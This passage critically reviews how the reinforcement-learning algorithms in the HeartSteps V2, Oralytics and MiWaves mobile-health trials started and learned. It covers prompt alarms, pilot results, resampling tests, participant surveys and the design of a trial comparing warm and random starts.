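Both teams also watched for participants who got too many or too few prompts. The published MiWaves rule raised an alarm if someone received prompts at more than 80% or fewer than 20% of decision times in a week. With 14 decisions a week, a participant whose prompt probability stayed at the upper limit of 0.8 would set off a false alarm in 45% of weeks. The Oralytics rule flagged participants who received a prompt at all 14 decision times or at none. At the same limit, it would produce a false alarm in only 4% of weeks, but it would miss a fault that sent 13 prompts in a week.

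Trella and colleagues report that neither trial detected an unreasonable number of prompts. This is surprising for MiWaves, because even with a sending probability of 0.5, chance alone should have put participants outside its limits about six times. The alarm may have been less sensitive than described. Neither check measures whether the prompts help, so a participant who got seven useless messages a week would not have triggered either one.

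### The HeartSteps V2 pilot

*Personalized HeartSteps* gives results for the first eight people who used the V2 algorithm. They wore a wristband for a week without the app, then received suggestions. The table compares their average steps in the 30 minutes after each decision time.

| Participant | Days in the study | First week | Afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 318 | 561 | +243 |
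| 7 | 56 | 344 | 575 | +231 |
| 1 | 36 | 252 | 424 | +172 |
| 3 | 32 | 163 | 295 | +132 |
| 8 | 18 | 282 | 388 | +106 |
| 6 | 43 | 215 | 314 | +99 |
| 2 | 22 | 361 | 419 | +57 |
| 4 | 75 | 369 | 330 | −38 |

Seven of the eight participants walked more, and the average gain was 125 steps per window. The 95% confidence interval is about 48 to 203 steps, so the increase is probably not just noise.

The comparison can't show what caused the increase. After the first week, participants got the app itself, anti-sedentary messages and a weekly planning exercise along with the suggestions, and the weather and their routines may also have changed. The suggestions alone are unlikely to account for the whole gain. In V1, each one added an average of 59 steps. The same effect in V2 would have raised the average by only 47 steps, even if the app had sent a suggestion at 80% of decision times.

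The increase is even harder to attribute to the warm start, because all eight participants had the prior from V1. Even if the suggestions caused the entire increase, a random start with the same suggestions might have produced as much. The designers called these results an initial assessment, and their closer look at two participants is more informative than the average.

Participant 4 did not respond to suggestions. The estimated effect for this person started above zero and fell below it, but the sending probability stayed between 0.2 and 0.4, above V2's floor of 0.1, because the estimate was still uncertain. Thompson sampling sends with probability 0.3 when the estimate is about half a standard deviation below the point where a suggestion becomes worthwhile. At a probability of 0.3, someone who is always available gets about ten suggestions a week.

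The designers thought this was probably too much for a three-month study that also sent other messages. They suggested sending less when an algorithm lacks evidence of a benefit. They did not rerun the data with another prior, so it isn't clear how much V1's favorable starting estimate prolonged the prompting.

Participant 7 responded strongly at first and received many suggestions. The estimated effect began to fall around July 10, but the sending probability didn't really start to drop until July 16, about 30 decision times later. V2's estimate of delayed effects should have lowered the probability sooner. Recalculating the probabilities without that estimate changed them less than the designers had hoped, so the estimate gave this participant only weak protection against fatigue while the effect was falling.

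V1 may have contributed to the delay because its estimate of delayed effects kept a fixed share of the calculation throughout the trial, even though V1 had very little data on people who received this many messages. The team began revising the algorithm in response to both cases, which is much easier in a pilot than in a registered trial.

### What the Oralytics algorithm learned

The first Oralytics trial enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024. Its primary analysis concerns whether a prompt improves the next brushing session. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* leaves that for separate work and asks whether the algorithm learned anything. For a situation $s$, it tracks the estimated benefit of a prompt divided by its uncertainty after each update $\tau$:

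$$z_\tau(s)=\frac{f(s)^\top\mu_\tau}{\sqrt{f(s)^\top\Sigma_\tau f(s)}}.$$

A steady rise in $z$ looks like learning, but a few lucky early results can also produce one. The researchers therefore used a resampling method that *Did we personalize?* had introduced with HeartSteps data:

1. They fitted a model of brushing and app use to each of the 72 participants with usable data.
2. They altered the models so that prompts had no effect in one situation, while keeping the effects in other situations as close as possible to the fitted ones.
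3. They reran the whole trial 500 times with these simulated people, using the real enrollment and update dates.
4. They checked whether the $z$ values from the real trial moved away from the range in the simulated trials.

They did this for 16 situations and highlighted three.

| Time of day | Average brushing score in the past week | Share of decision times with a prompt | Opened the app the day before | What the algorithm seemed to learn | Could chance explain it? |
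|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% | No | Prompts help | Unlikely |
| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% | Yes | Prompts don't help | Unlikely |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% | No | Prompts help | Yes |

In the middle row's situation, the warm-start prior gave a probability of about 82% that a message would help, but the trial's data led the algorithm to the opposite conclusion. The simulated trials began with the same prior, so the prior can't explain the difference. In this situation, at least, the pilot data were misleading, and the prior was wide enough for new data to outweigh them.

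But one situation out of 16 is limited evidence. About one in 20 comparisons would pass the usual significance threshold even if the algorithm had learned nothing, and all 16 depend on the same five coefficients. The test also checks only whether the algorithm's estimates changed more than chance would explain, not whether participants brushed better as a result.

The prior's noise variance also closely matched the trial data. The team had set it to 3,878 from the pilot, and the variance of each participant's brushing scores averaged 3,883 in the trial. But an algorithm that pools everyone's data also has to treat lasting differences between people as noise, so the best value was probably somewhat higher.

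The researchers then used the simulated participants to compare the pooled algorithm with one that learned separately for each person. Pooling gave an average score of 69.7 seconds against 69.4, a difference of about half a percent. For the person at the 25th percentile, the two were indistinguishable. The researchers concluded that pooling was worthwhile, but the gain is tiny. Because their simulator did not allow a prompt to make anyone brush worse, they also couldn't test whether pooling hurts people who respond badly. Both versions used the same prior, and a rerun with a neutral one would have estimated what the pilot data contributed.

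### How MiWaves participants judged it

The MiWaves pilot ran from March to May 2024 with 122 young adults. They completed 77% of their check-ins, and 112 of them answered a survey at the end. Respondents rated the number of messages 1.95 on average, on a scale from 1 (too few) to 3 (too many). They rated the convenience of the timing 2.24 on average, where 3 was best. 73% said that no message had arrived at an inconvenient time, and 72% said that they had never wanted a message but not received one.

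These ratings suggest that the early messages didn't annoy most people. But the ten people who skipped the survey may have been the least satisfied. If all ten had received badly timed messages, the share with that complaint would be 33% instead of 27%. Some complaints had nothing to do with learning, because messages followed check-ins and participants could not change their check-in times after enrolling. A student with a class at that hour had the same problem every week.

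The trial had a single group, and its registry entry, reproduced in Syfrah (2023), lists two primary outcomes: the share of people who downloaded the app and the share who rated it positively. The trial can show that a prior-based start is acceptable to most volunteers, but it had no random start for comparison, and its prior was close to neutral.

### Trials with comparison groups

The second phase of Oralytics will have a control group. The team planned to begin in spring 2025, but Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence* lists a registered start date of January 2026 and a planned completion date of September 2027, so final results are not yet due. According to MedPath's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, 230 adults are randomly assigned, after two weeks with an electric toothbrush and standard instructions, either to continue as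 before or to also receive 19 weeks of coaching from the Oralytics app. Because both groups brush with the same device over the same months, the trial avoids the main weakness of the HeartSteps pilot.

Other trials have used comparison groups. DIAMANTE, a three-group trial, sends text messages to encourage physical activity and uses reinforcement learning to personalize them in one group. Gazi and colleagues also cite REINFORCE, a trial of messages about taking medication, and PEARL, a four-group trial of an exercise assistant.

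Such trials cannot isolate the effect of the starting policy. The difference between a learning group and a group without messages combines the effects of the messages, the learning and the starting policy. Adding a group that gets random messages throughout separates out the effect of the messages, but not the effects of learning and the starting policy from each other. That would require two learning groups that differ only in how they start, and DIAMANTE has only one learning group.

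### A direct comparison of the two starts

HeartSteps V2, Oralytics and MiWaves each started all their participants the same way, so none of them directly compared a warm start with a random one. A direct test would randomly assign new users to one of the two starts and keep everything else the same, including the messages, blocked times, probability limits and update schedule. The warm group would begin with the earlier trial's prior. The random group would receive prompts with probability 0.5 for two weeks, and its algorithm would then learn from a neutral prior.

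A third group that got random prompts at the warm-start group's average rate would make the result much easier to interpret. In the invented example from the last section, the warm start sent prompts with probability 0.69, and all of its advantage came from sending more of them, so random prompts at that probability would have done just as well. If the warm-start group did better than the third group, the earlier trial had supplied useful knowledge about when or whom to prompt. If the two did equally well, a prompting rate from the earlier trial would have been enough.

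The groups must not share data, because a pooled algorithm would apply what it learned from random prompts to the warm group. Pooling within a group also makes participants' results depend on each other. The simplest solution is to train the algorithm separately for each person, as V2 did. Testing pooling would require several independent copies of the algorithm in each group.

The main outcomes would be the average reward in the first two weeks and retention after 30 days. Both need careful definitions:

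- The reward has to include people who delete the app. A wristband that reports steps independently of the app can supply their data.
- App opening is a poor measure of retention. Drink Less users opened the app about three times as often in the hour after a notification, so whichever group received more prompts would look more loyal. Deleting the app, muting notifications and no longer wearing the wristband are better signs.

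Such a trial has to be large because each person starts only once, so the trial can't use the repeated comparisons within people that make micro-randomized trials efficient. The table shows how many people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting various differences between two groups. The last row uses the invented example with accurate prior information and assumes that a baseline week removes differences in how much people normally walk.

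| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Retention of 50% against 60% | About 385 |
| Retention of 50% against 55% | About 1,560 |
| First-week reward in the invented example | Nearly 1,900 |

If a trial the size of the first Oralytics study had divided its participants between two ways of starting the algorithm, it could have reliably detected only differences in retention of about 31 percentage points or more. A public app with thousands of new users would be a better place to compare them than a clinic.

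The trial should also continue well beyond the second week. The random group may do worse at first and then catch up, because its algorithm has balanced data on both actions and no earlier mistakes to correct. By the twelfth week, this group could have the better policy, although only participants who stayed in the trial would benefit.
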